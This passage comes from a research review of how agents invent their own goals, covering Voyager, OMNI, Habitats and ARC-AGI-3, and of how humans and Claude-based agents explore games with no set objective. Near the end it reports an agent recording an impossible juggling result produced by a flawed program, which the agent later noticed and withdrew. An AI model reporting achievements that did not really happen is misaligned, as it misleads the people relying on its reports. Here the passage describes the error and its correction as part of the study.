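Voyager comes closer than LMA3 to what a player does after the dragon, since it always has a next task and fits the task to where it is. But the tasks come from a narrow range. *VoyagerVision* (2025) points out that the prompt for proposing them concentrates on collecting the game's resources, from wood up to diamond. Voyager also couldn't see the game, so to show that it could build a house and a portal to the Nether, Wang and colleagues had people judge its work or break the building into steps. Every task serves the prompt's instruction to "discover as many diverse things as possible". In this report's terms, Voyager invents subgoals for an exploratory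 final goal that its designers gave it.

### Learnable but dull

An agent that judges success perfectly can still keep choosing dull goals. If it picks goals by learning progress, it can spend forever on minor variations of something it already does, because each variation gives it something new to learn. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of rearranging silverware, and argues that formulas for novelty don't solve the problem because an agent can satisfy them with results that differ only superficially. *OMNI* instead asks a language model which tasks people would find interesting, and multiplies the weight of the dull ones by 0.001.

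Suppose the agent is making progress of 0.30 on "collect seven wood" and 0.10 on "make a stone pickaxe", and practises each task in proportion to its weight. If learning progress alone sets the weights, the agent spends 75% of its time collecting wood. If the model labels that task dull, its weight is multiplied by 0.001, to 0.0003, and its share of the time falls to about 0.3%. The filter has no effect if only dull tasks show any progress, because the program rescales the weights to add up to 1, which cancels the multiplication.

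Zhang and colleagues tested the filter in a version of Crafter without hunger or enemies. They used 15 of the game's achievements as the interesting tasks and added 90 dull ones, such as collecting a particular number of logs, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. They counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| Tasks learned | Random choice | Learning progress | Learning progress with filter |
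|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting (of 15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Interesting and dull (of 105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |

The agent with the filter learned more tasks overall even though it hardly practised the dull ones. The filter also helped in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, but the agent mastered only eight of them, compared with four when it used learning progress alone.

In Crafter, the model's choices were almost as useful as perfect knowledge of which tasks the researchers had labelled interesting. This is a limited test of taste, because the interesting tasks came from the achievement list written by Crafter's designer, and most of the dull ones were the same tasks with a number attached. The filter also worked when the dull tasks were synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", or combinations of two interesting tasks. Combinations are less obviously dull, since a player who wants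 to build a bridge has to combine tasks all the time.

### Goals written as code

A list of 1,128 tasks is still finite. In a simulated kitchen with no fixed list, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write the tasks as well as select them. GPT-4 proposed new tasks in English, based on which ones the agent could and couldn't do, and wrote a test for each in code. Each test is a sequence of conditions that the kitchen must meet, such as the apple being in the agent's hand and then not being in it. A program can check these conditions reliably, so the agent doesn't need a language model to judge every attempt. The agent learned more tasks this way than agents whose new tasks came from a random generator, although the researchers could only test each agent on tasks that had come up in training.

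A test written in code gives consistent results, but it may not check what the English description says. GPT-4 proposed the goal "Slice the potato with the knife", but the test for it passes if the agent sees a potato, then sees a knife, and then the potato is sliced, whatever the agent used to slice it. In another example, GPT-4 translated a randomly generated test into English. The code required a knife in a pot, but the translation described a spatula in the pot and a knife in the microwave. If a goal consists of a description and a measure of success, a mismatch between them means that the agent trains on a mixture of two different goals.

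*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) has the model write the environment in code too, so the agent can get a new obstacle course along with the goal of crossing it. The archive of past tasks soon grows too long for the model to read at once, so the program shows it a small batch of related tasks to build on. The program then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive, and the model judges whether it is different enough to be interesting. The method relies on models being better at judging a proposal than at making one. It also requires a world that a program can rewrite, which rules out most commercial games and the physical world.

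*Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL*, from 2024, keeps the world fixed and has a language model write each goal as a reward function, taking into account estimates of how difficult and learnable goals are. A single goal-conditioned agent then practises the goals according to its learning progress. In preliminary experiments, more of the goals were learnable than with a version of OMNI-EPIC adapted to the same agent.

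An agent's success rate can be a poor guide to what it can learn. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) describes a team of soldiers in the strategy game StarCraft that lost every battle, so its measured progress was zero. But recordings showed the soldiers winning most of the fight and then appearing to panic in front of the last enemy. A model that watched the recordings recommended more practice on the same battle, and the team went on to win about 80% of the time. The model chose from a fixed set of battles rather than inventing goals, but a goal generator could use the same information.

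The cost of these queries limits the approach in practice. A single LMA3 run of 10,000 episodes cost about $240 at 2023 prices, and Colas and colleagues estimated that training a more capable agent for a million episodes would cost over $20,000. *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes having the model write a reusable function that generates goals. The agent can then run this function as often as needed, and the model only has to adjust it.

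### Habitats

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, a project at Google DeepMind, go furthest in letting a system produce its own objectives. Habitats maintains a population of pairs. Each pair consists of a reward function written in Python and a policy trained on that reward and nothing else. In every generation, the program goes through the following steps:

1. It trains a new policy from scratch for each new reward. Older policies stay as they are.
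2. It tests every policy under every reward. Let $F_{ij}$ be the average return of policy $i$ under reward $j$.
3. It keeps pair $i$ only if no other policy does better under reward $i$, and policy $i$ also beats random actions:

$$F_{ii} = \max_k F_{ki} \quad\text{and}\quad F_{ii} > F_{\text{random},\,i}$$

4. A language model called the Planner reads the results and decides how many new rewards to create. For each one it picks up to three surviving pairs as parents, or none, and writes an instruction such as "combine these two".
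5. A second model, the Mutator, turns each instruction into code. The program checks that the code runs, and gives the Mutator up to four attempts.

In the dragon game, for example, one pair could reward the agent for the height it reaches, another for the height of the tower it builds and a third for the depth of the hole it digs, all measured in blocks.

| Policy trained for | Height reached | Tower built | Hole dug |
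|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Building towers | 40 | 12 | 0 |
| Digging | 0 | 0 | 50 |

The tower builder gets higher than the climber by standing on its own tower, so the climbing pair fails the survival test, and both its reward and its policy are removed. The test removes rewards that no policy can learn in the available time, because a policy trained on one of these won't reliably beat random actions. It can also remove a good goal, such as climbing, if training on a different reward achieves that goal better.

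The Planner also receives two summary figures. The program first rescales each column to run from 0 to 1. Specialist quality is then the average score of the policies on their own rewards, here $(0.75 + 1 + 1)/3 \approx 0.92$. Behavioural diversity compares the policies' rows in pairs. With $v_i$ for the rescaled row of policy $i$, the distance between two policies is

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i \rVert\, \lVert v_j \rVert}$$

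which is 0 if they have the same pattern of strengths and 1 if they do well under entirely different rewards. The climber and the builder are 0.29 apart, the digger is 1 away from both, and the average, 0.76, is the diversity. If quality is high but diversity is low, the Planner's prompt tells it to try radical changes. In the opposite case, it should propose simpler rewards.

Bolouri and colleagues ran Habitats three times in each of four environments. One was a card table with 32 cards, a hand that holds one card and three slots for laying cards down. The other three were standard simulated bodies: a pole balanced on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged "cheetah". They compared Habitats with two simpler systems. In one, the Mutator varied surviving rewards without a Planner. In the other, it wrote each reward from scratch, with no parent rewards to work from.

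Habitats ended with an average diversity of 0.38 across the four environments, compared with 0.22 for the system without a Planner and 0.16 for the system without parents. It had the highest final diversity in every environment. Its average final specialist quality was also slightly higher, at 0.85, compared with 0.82 without a Planner and 0.75 without parents.

Two things weaken the comparison. With only three runs, chance has a large effect on the results. Two sets of card-table runs with apparently identical settings ended with diversities of 0.61 and 0.49. The three systems' figures also aren't on the same scale, because each system's diversity depends on its own collection of rewards.

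A further test avoided the second problem. Before the evolution began, the researchers chose ten card tasks, such as laying cards in ascending order or making a full house, and kept them out of the prompts. Afterwards they took 15 policies from each system and, for each task, trained a controller to switch between them. They compared the result with an agent trained from scratch on that task for 20,000 episodes. A score of 50% means the two did equally well, with ties counting as half a win.

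| Controller's training | Habitats | No Planner | No parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 episodes | 47% | 48% | 37% |
| 10,000 episodes | 62% | 53% | 47% |
| 20,000 episodes | 62% | 57% | 47% |

So policies that had evolved for other purposes were useful on tasks the system had never received, and Habitats' were the most useful given enough training. With 10,000 episodes, Habitats had a modest lead over the agent trained from scratch, beating it on three tasks, tying on five and losing on the full house, with mixed results on the tenth. The comparison leaves out the computation used to evolve the policies. The "unseen" tasks were also not entirely new to Habitats, which had evolved very similar objectives by itself. One of the ten tasks was to lay cards in the pattern A–B–A, and one evolved objective, the "Symmetric Sandwich", rewarded exactly that.

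None of the policies in Habitats chooses its objective. The cheetah that learned to gallop backwards doesn't receive a goal as an input, and it will gallop backwards for as long as someone runs the policy. The Planner, the Mutator and the survival rule form an outer process that creates objectives and assigns a new policy to each. In the dragon game, this process would produce one player who kills dragons and another who builds towers, but no player who switches from one to the other. One could call the whole system a single agent, as Colas and colleagues did in 2020 with the part of Agent57 that mixes its rewards, but that larger agent pursues its designers' objective of keeping its population skilled and varied.

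### Whether any of this is open-ended

Hughes and colleagues define an open-ended system as one that keeps producing things an observer can learn from but can't yet predict. None of these experiments ran long enough to show that. Voyager's lasted 160 rounds, and the longest Habitats runs lasted 30 generations. Bolouri and colleagues say they can't claim unbounded evolution because their environments were bounded and their runs were short.

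The systems also began to repeat themselves within these limits. LMA3's model kept proposing recipes. On the card table, Habitats first produced objectives that differed in kind, such as ascending order, matching triplets and sums. Many later ones combined earlier ideas. For example, after the Symmetric Sandwich came a Prime Sandwich, a Composite Sandwich and a High-Odd/Low-Even Sandwich. An observer who had seen a few of these could have guessed the Odd Sandwich that appeared in another run.

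The decline isn't always steady. In one run, a policy trained on a complicated arithmetic objective did better at four simpler objectives than the policies trained for them, and replaced those policies on all four. The population narrowed, and then the Planner and Mutator filled it with new kinds of objective. Over 30 generations, diversity on the card table levelled off at around 0.6. This figure measures how much the policies within one generation differ from each other, so it can stay level while everything in the population changes, and it doesn't measure whether novelty accumulates.

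Colas and colleagues attribute LMA3's recipes to the small kitchen, and a larger world would surely help. But even a small world has plenty of possible goals. Habitats' card table has 6,561 possible positions. If a goal is any set of positions that counts as success, there are $2^{6561}$ goals, a number with 1,976 digits. Only the goals that anyone would think worth pursuing run out, and in these systems their supply depends on the language model.

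The choice of model made a large difference in Habitats. On the card table, final diversity was 0.49 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.38 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 with Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest of the three. A better model can produce more varied goals, but a newer one may not, as Gemini 3.8 Flash's lower score shows. Pantè and colleagues accept that any such method inherits its model's weaknesses as well as its strengths. For example, GPT-4's copper sword was a reasonable guess from the text, because it fits the pattern of the game's other swords, but the game had no such item. All these systems worked in worlds that people have written a lot about, or with familiar things like cards, keys and kitchens. In a world whose rules nobody had described, the model would have less information to draw on, and the agent would depend more on finding out for itself what is possible.

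The prompts also matter. The description of the cheetah that both models received lists "running backward" among its examples of interesting objectives, although Bolouri and colleagues present the backward gallop as a behaviour that emerged without a target. The description of the hopper lists hopping as high as possible, which another evolved policy learned to do. Some results went beyond the examples. On the cart, one policy kept the pole hanging straight down while moving along the track, whereas people normally train this system to balance the pole upright.

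Colas and colleagues argue that people learn most of their goals from other people, and that an agent developing in isolation has no reason to arrive at goals that humans care about. They would therefore not see human influence as a defect. Their argument is a good one for using a language model if the aim is a useful agent, but the agent's taste then comes from outside it. In OMNI, a model of human interests labels tasks dull or interesting, and it uses the agent's history only as a record of what the agent can do. A person who has built thirty castles may be tired of castles and still love building bridges, but two OMNI agents with the same skills would get the same labels even if their histories differed.

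None of these systems changes its top-level instruction. Voyager will keep looking for diverse things, and OMNI's agent will keep learning as many different skills as possible, however many it already has. They invent tasks to serve a purpose that someone else wrote down. Such an agent won't run out of things to do after killing the dragon, because that was only one of its tasks.

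## How people and trained agents explore a game without instructions

A person who picks up an unfamiliar game has no prompt like Voyager's with instructions on what to look for. Researchers have recorded what people do then in a few games simple enough to analyse, including Crafter, which trained agents can also play.

### Twenty minutes in Crafter

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 or older play Crafter for up to 20 minutes, stopping sooner if they liked. A short video showed what each button did. Nobody told the players what to aim for, and the screen showed no score. If their character died, they started again in a new world. To make the game easier to learn, the researchers lengthened its daylight hours and removed five advanced actions.

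They also trained agents for a million steps each, with 13 agents for each of three rewards:

- NovelD is an intrinsic reward that pays most when the agent crosses from familiar territory into unfamiliar territory. It uses random network distillation to measure novelty.
- APT is an intrinsic reward for visiting as wide a variety of states as possible.
- The extrinsic reward is Crafter's usual one, mainly for unlocking achievements.

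Another agent acted at random. People took about five steps a second, so a full session was about 6,000 steps. At that speed, a million steps would take about 56 hours.

Lidayan and colleagues scored exploration in five ways. Crafter's achievements form a tree, because some of them require others first.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Mean achievements | Average share of achievements unlocked per episode |
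| Map coverage | Average share of the map visited per episode |
| Overall achievements | Share of achievements unlocked at least once in all episodes |
| Breadth | How much of the tree the player completed, level by level, up to the first unfinished level |
| Depth | How far along the tree the player's most advanced achievement was |

The adults explored best, scoring higher than the agents with intrinsic rewards on all five measures and higher than the children on all but breadth. The agents with the extrinsic reward beat the other agents on most measures and did about as well as adults on mean achievements, which is almost exactly what they were rewarded for. But the agents needed over 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar scores.

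Some of the gap between people and agents comes from experience. About three-quarters of the children and half of the adults had played Minecraft, so they could guess that trees give wood, while the agents started with no such knowledge. The comparison among the agents is fairer because they all used the same learning algorithm, but those trained on the extrinsic reward still had an advantage, since four of the five scores count achievements.

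The players didn't know that the achievements existed. A player who made a pickaxe and spent the rest of the session digging a spiral tunnel would have scored little more than one who made the pickaxe and quit. The scores therefore measure how much of the designer's list of achievements players found by themselves, and leave out most of what a player might invent.

Skilled players also explored differently from one another. Among the children, those with more breadth had more depth (a correlation of 0.51), mainly because weak players had little of either. The adults showed no such link. Some adults built on what they had already made, while others preferred to try many unrelated things.

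### Novelty first, control later?

Lidayan and colleagues then calculated how well each player's behaviour fitted three common intrinsic rewards. They defined a state by what the player was facing, what they were carrying and whether their health, food, water or energy had just gone up. They left out steps that only moved the character.

The first measure was entropy, which is high when a player divides their time evenly among many states. If $p(s)$ is the share of time spent in state $s$, entropy in bits is

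$$H = -\sum_s p(s)\,\log_2 p(s)$$

A player who stays in one state has an entropy of 0, and one who divides their time equally among eight states has 3 bits. The second measure was an estimate of information gain based on counts. The first try of an action in a given state adds 0.69 to it, and the hundredth adds 0.01. The third was empowerment, which is how much a player's actions affect what happens next. The researchers estimated it from the results each player had seen and added it up over all states.

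Players with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements. Information gain was not consistently linked to achievements. The researchers suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by pressing every button in front of every object, even though most of those actions do nothing. *What can AI Learn from Human Exploration?*, an earlier abstract from the project, reported significant correlations for all three measures, so the result for information gain may depend on details of the analysis.

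None of these correlations shows that players were seeking entropy or empowerment. Making a pickaxe puts a new item in the inventory, which creates a new state. A new state tends to raise entropy and can add to the total for empowerment, so a player who makes progress for any reason will tend to score higher on both.

Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that novelty may be a better guide early in exploration and control a better guide later. The formulas could produce some of this pattern by themselves. If a player divides their time evenly among states, going from 10 states to 100 raises entropy from 3.3 to 6.6 bits, but the next 90 states add less than 1 bit. Empowerment is a sum, so those 90 states could add as much to it as the previous 90 did.

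The APT agents were rewarded for visiting varied states, but surprisingly, they ended with lower entropy than the other trained agents. APT measures variety in an abstract description of the game, which may not match the researchers' description.

### Players who said their goals aloud

Some players talked to themselves while playing. Lidayan and colleagues had transcripts from 17 children and 23 adults. The children spoke about 16 words a minute and the adults about 8. Many remarks named a goal, such as "I need to mine some stuff". One player said "maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die", a purely exploratory goal that no designer would reward.

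The researchers had ChatGPT label each remark as a goal, a question, both or neither, and kept only the 10 children and 12 adults who had made at least five remarks. Goals made up 21% of the children's remarks and 10% of the adults'. Children whose remarks included a larger share of goals unlocked more achievements per episode, with a correlation of 0.8 ($p = 0.005$). The children's share of questions was not linked to achievements, and neither share was linked to achievements among the adults.

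Saying a goal aloud may help a child keep to it, as some psychologists have argued. But a child who is doing well also has more goals to announce, because children plan a stone pickaxe only after finding out that stone can be mined. The correlation of 0.8 could also be much too high, since the study tested several correlations with ten children, and Lidayan and colleagues call for a larger study to confirm it.

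### Choosing what to learn

Crafter allows so many activities that it is hard to tell why a player picked one. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave people only four activities. Each used a different family of cartoon monsters. The player guessed which of two foods a monster liked, then saw whether the guess was right. In three families, a monster's appearance determined which food it liked, with rules of increasing difficulty. In the fourth, the food was random, so there was nothing to learn.

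After 15 compulsory guesses for each family, 382 people made 250 guesses, choosing freely among the families each time. They received one dollar however well they did. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The other 186 had no goal beyond finishing the 250 guesses. The table shows how the two groups divided their time.

| Family | Told to learn | No stated goal |
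|---|---|---|
| Easiest rule | 21% | 33% |
| Harder rule | 19% | 21% |
| Hardest rule | 23% | 22% |
| Random | 37% | 23% |

People given no goal tended to choose the easiest family, but 52 of them (28%) still mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 (45%) of those told to learn.

The people told to learn spent more time on the random family than on any other, much like a curious agent in front of a noisy TV. Their choice was reasonable at first, because they expected a test on all four families and kept getting this one wrong. But the instruction led some to work on it in vain when they could have been learning the hardest rule.

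To find out what guided the choices, Ten and colleagues modelled the value of each family as

$$U = w_{PC}\,PC + w_{LP}\,LP$$

$PC$ is the share of correct answers in the player's last 15 guesses for that family, and $LP$ is learning progress, the change in that share between the earlier and later guesses. The weights $w_{PC}$ and $w_{LP}$ differ from person to person. Someone with a negative $w_{PC}$ prefers families they often get wrong, which draws them to the random family. Someone with a positive $w_{LP}$ prefers families where their results are changing, and should eventually leave the random one.

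For over 70% of people in each group, the model with both terms fitted their choices better than a model with either term alone. Among people whose choices depended mainly on one term, 64% of those who followed learning progress mastered all three families, compared with 35% of those who preferred whatever they got wrong most.

However, the average weight on learning progress was close to zero in both groups (0.08 and 0.06 on a normalised scale, with standard deviations above 0.6). Many people must therefore have had negative weights, meaning they tended to avoid families where their results were changing. The experiment is good evidence that learning progress affects people's choices, but weak evidence that people in general seek it. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, by Poli, Meyer and colleagues, offers more direct support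 for the idea that people seek learning progress. In their experiment, people who could move freely between environments were more likely to stay in one where they were making more progress, and both expected progress and novelty affected where they went next.

### Making things that lead to other things

Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023), in *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, studied people who were playing for fun. In *Little Alchemy 2*, players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine two elements at a time to make new ones. Fire and earth make lava, for example, and lava and sea make primordial soup. There are 720 elements to find, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. The researchers had records of 29,493 players over three weeks. On average, players tried 158 combinations and ended with 51 elements.

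Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of new elements it can help make. Combining life with clay produces a human, which can help make 83 elements, while combining life with space produces an alien, which can help make one. This measure is simpler than the one in the Crafter study, but both count what a player can do next.

The researchers compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried instead. Players tended to choose combinations likely to produce empowering elements (an effect of 0.38) and, to a lesser extent, elements they hadn't used much (0.22). But they had a much stronger preference for elements they had just used (1.76), partly because the game leaves these on the screen after a failed attempt. They also preferred combinations that were likely to work at all. When the researchers compared successes only with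 successes and failures only with failures, the effect of empowerment remained but was much smaller (0.08).

The players didn't have the list of combinations, so they must have guessed from everyday knowledge that a human would be more useful than an alien. To test this, Brändle and colleagues made two smaller games with the same structure. *Tiny Alchemy* kept the familiar names and pictures, while *Tiny Pixels* scrambled the pictures and replaced the names with words such as "Flut" and "Snay".

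| | *Tiny Alchemy* | *Tiny Pixels* |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 97 | 98 |
| Average attempts | 466 | 159 |
| Average elements found | 89 | 28 |
| Effect of empowerment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Effect of trying less-used elements | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When the elements had no familiar meanings, players no longer favoured empowering ones and gave up much sooner, even though the researchers paid for each new element in both versions. Like agents that get their goals from a language model, people seem to be good at guessing what is worth trying only in a world that resembles one they know.

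The records also show that players were more likely to continue if their last two attempts had produced empowering elements. They were more likely to quit if those attempts had merely succeeded, and Brändle and colleagues suggest that people like to end on a success. Making an alien, for example, was a natural place to stop because it gave the player something new but little to do with it.

### The games people make up

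In *Little Alchemy 2*, a player chooses among combinations the designer put there. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied goals that people invent. They put participants in a simulated child's bedroom with balls, blocks, furniture and a bin, and asked each to make up a single-player game and a way to score it. They collected 98 games, including one that involved throwing a ball so that it bounced off the wall and came back.

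The researchers translated each game by hand into a short program. The program reads a record of a player's actions and returns a score, so it does the same job as the measure of success in a goal-conditioned agent. Every program describes how to play and how to score, and some also describe how to set up the room or when the game ends. Words such as "then" and "until" let the program specify both a result and how the player must reach it. In one game, the player had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. Walking over and putting the block down would be easier, so the rule about staying on the rug is an unnecessary obstacle of the kind Suits thought essential to games.

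Davidson and colleagues found that people reused a few ideas and added unusual ones. They counted 126 different structures in the programs, ignoring which objects were involved. The five most common made up 47.5% of all uses, and 63 appeared only once. The games also reflected common sense about objects. People threw balls and stacked blocks, a few threw blocks, and nobody proposed stacking balls.

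The researchers then built a program to generate new games. It learned to weigh 89 features of each game to tell human games from versions with randomly altered parts, such as an instruction to put a desk in a chair. It then changed and recombined games, keeping the best ones of many different types. People who rated the results couldn't distinguish generated games from human ones when a participant had also invented a game of that type. Generated games of other types got lower ratings on average. Their parts made sense separately but didn't always belong together, as in a game that combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks.

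This shows well what people invent when a researcher asks for a game, but not how often they do so unasked. Davidson and colleagues mention one person who clearly did, Gareth Wild, who set himself the completion goal of parking in every space in a supermarket car park.

### Play after the ending

Little data exists on what players do after finishing a game's main story. Speedrunning and playing without armour show that some players adopt their own rules, but these practices may be rare even though they are well known. Estimating how common they are would require records of the same players before and after they finish the story, with enough detail to distinguish completing a collection from wandering around.

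None of these experiments provides that. Crafter has no ending, and Ten and colleagues stopped everyone after 250 guesses. *Little Alchemy 2* comes closest, because a player can complete its collection. But only 9 of the 29,493 players found all 720 elements during the three weeks, and about 11% found more than 100. Nearly everyone left long before running out of things to find, so completing the collection can't explain why most players of that game stopped.

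People can also quit a game, whereas the trained agents had to keep choosing actions until someone ended their run. Many children in the Crafter study quit early, including some who were making very rapid progress. The time a person spends in a game therefore reflects what else they could be doing as well as how interesting the game is.

### Discovering a goal that someone else has hidden

A player who starts the dragon game knowing nothing about it might work out that killing the dragon brings up the credits. That player has discovered a goal the designer set, and could have guessed wrong. A player who decides to build a cathedral instead can't be wrong in this way, because they are choosing their own goal rather than guessing the designer's.

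ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether agents can discover goals. An agent has to explore unfamiliar games, infer their rules and goals, and plan what to do without instructions (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists "goal-setting" as one of the four abilities tested, along with exploration, modelling and planning. Goal-setting here means identifying the right future state when the game gives few rewards along the way. An agent would get no credit for inventing an enjoyable game of its own with the same pieces.

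The scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a language model to the game and determines what the model retains from earlier steps. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's own reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The table gives the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, including those that TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports for the Provider Adapter harness.

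| Harness | Reasoning setting | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Maximum | 62.7% | about $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | High | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Provider Adapter | None | 96.7% | not given |

Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none" than on the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. What the model could carry over from earlier steps mattered more than how much it reasoned at each step. This makes sense when the goal is hidden, because an agent has to combine clues from many actions to work out what the game is about, and it loses time if it has to rediscover them.

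OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of one game when the harness retained its reasoning and condensed the conversation. At the time, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game. TNW points out that Sol's 7.8%, which many people compared with Astra's 99.9%, came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the improvement from Sol to Astra is from 7.8% to 62.7%.

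## What language-model agents do when no task is set

The games in ARC-AGI-3 have goals, although players must work out what they are. The simulated island in *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) has no goal to find. The MIT researchers left 13 language-model agents alone there for 30 hours each and recorded what they did.

### An island with nothing to win

The island is about 110 metres long and has several raised platforms. The tallest, the Spire, is too high to reach with a simple jump. The island also has twelve blocks, a rock and a ring. An agent can walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw an object. The simulator sends it a text list of every object, with its position, size and colour, but no pictures, and the agent replies with text commands. Objects fall and collide much as they do in real life, except that a rock that lands hard enough produces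 new blocks. The island has no score and no way to win.

Each agent was a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running the model Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers left the model unchanged and added a body, a folder of text files for memory, and a program that began each session with the word "Begin". A coding assistant normally stops when it thinks it has finished and waits for its user. But whenever one of these agents stopped, the program sent a message asking it to continue doing whatever it wanted.

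The instructions named no activity, but one file told the agent that it was naturally curious, got bored easily and loved exploring and learning. The project's replay page, also called *Is this Machine Playing?*, describes this as "a curious disposition and no goal". Strictly, an agent told to love exploring has an exploratory goal, though a very loose one.

Each run consisted of 30 one-hour sessions. After each session, the program restored the island to its original state, and the agent lost its conversation and everything it had built but kept its files. It recorded events in one file and knowledge in another, and read these notes at the start of the next session. Cloos and colleagues introduced the resets because agents in long sessions became less active after a few hours and often fell into loops of doing nothing. Without them, the agents might not have stayed busy.

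### Thirty hours of activity

In its first hour, agent 9 tried to climb the Spire and failed. It recorded in its notes, as a fact, that the rock couldn't be placed. It later found that this was wrong, stacked two blocks on the rock and jumped from there onto the Spire. It then discovered that throwing the rock made new blocks, and spent most of its fourth hour spelling its name, Eko, with 31 of them. In the fifth hour it threw the ring too hard, lost it in the sea and built a heart out of blocks as a memorial. Later it used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at ten blocks arranged as pins.

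The other agents began with the same island and files, but their runs differed greatly. Eight of the 13 reached the Spire, the earliest in hour 2 and the latest in hour 30. Four built a column at least ten blocks high, while Agent 12 never stepped onto a raised platform.

From hour 15, agent 9 laid a new pattern on the ground each hour. It made a sundial, a star and an octagon, then constellations such as Orion. Agent 12 spent most of its run this way, drawing a new figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions. At the start of each session, it read the list of figures it had already made and chose one that wasn't on it. After drawing an anchor, for example, it drew a sailboat to go with it.

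Cloos and colleagues regard this as variation on a theme, which is typical of play, but it can also look like an agent running out of ideas. Habitats, the system that evolved its own rewards, similarly followed its Symmetric Sandwich with several other sandwiches. An observer could have guessed that agent 12 would make another figure in the next hour, but not which one. The resets may have encouraged this habit, since a figure takes less than an hour to make and a list of figures survives in the notes. The researchers also counted how many different activities each agent tried, but this can't show whether an agent had run out of ideas, because they used a fixed list of activities and the count would level off even if the agent kept inventing new things.

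The agents also spent time doing nothing. After building a spiral galaxy in hour 17, agent 9 wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge, then answered each of a series of automatic messages with a full stop. The researchers label these periods "resting" because the agents often described them as deliberate breaks. But an agent with nothing more to do could not end the session, and a full stop is about the shortest reply it could give. The behaviour could therefore be rest or the closest the agent could come to quitting.

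### Four signs of play

Cloos and colleagues looked for four signs of play, drawn from writers such as Suits and the historian Johan Huizinga:

- **Self-made rules.** Agent 1 placed eight blocks around a monument and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground.
- **Repetition with variation.** The same agent started by throwing a block and catching it, then over many hours added greater heights, rules about timing and more objects, until it was juggling.
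- **Make-believe.** Agent 10 arranged twelve blocks as a clock face. When the real time was four o'clock, it went and stood in the position of the hour hand.
- **Goals held lightly.** Agents pursued goals that seemed to serve no further purpose, and changed or dropped them along the way. Agent 1 tried to put the ring on top of the Spire, found that it didn't fit, and tried two other platforms instead.

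Agents could also be strict about whether they had met goals they set themselves. Without being asked, Agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two blocks and recorded 50 successful cycles in 2.4 seconds. It then noticed, also unprompted, that this was impossible, because a single throw took about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. The program had been grabbing each block again just after releasing it. The agent withdrew the record, added a pause long enough for the blocks to fall, and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

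The researchers used language models to look for these signs in two ways. In the first, a model read the transcripts and notes of one run at a time and listed every episode that showed at least one sign. Talking about an activity didn't count unless the agent also did something on the island, and the researchers told the model it could report no episodes. The model found 495 episodes in the 13 main runs, an average of 38 per run.

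In the second, Claude Opus 5 rated episodes from 0 to 100 on each sign, guided by descriptions of human play. For self-made rules, someone who only moves a ball to a target scores 0, and someone who insists on bouncing it exactly three times before each attempt scores 50. Opus 5 compared Opus 4.7 with two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, without knowing which was which. Over the first ten hours, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Haiku 4.5 on every sign.

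These scores are totals, so they reflect how much an agent did as well as how playful it was. Ten episodes rated 50 outscore four rated 100. The criteria are also generous in places. In the first method, any new goal that the agent sets itself counts under self-made rules, so one of the listed episodes is agent 1's decision to climb the Spire. For the fourth sign, the judge in the second method gives 50 points to someone who decides to build a tower and adjusts it when it wobbles. A paid builder would show the same flexibility, so the score can't establish that an agent acts for the activity's own sake.

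### What thirty hours taught them

Cloos and colleagues then gave the 13 agents four tasks, with one hour for each on a fresh copy of the island. They compared these agents with 13 inexperienced ones that had the same model and persona but empty memory files.

| Task | Experienced agents | Inexperienced agents |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
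| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 failed | more than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | similar heights, but two agents reached only 4 blocks | similar heights, and every agent got above 4 blocks |

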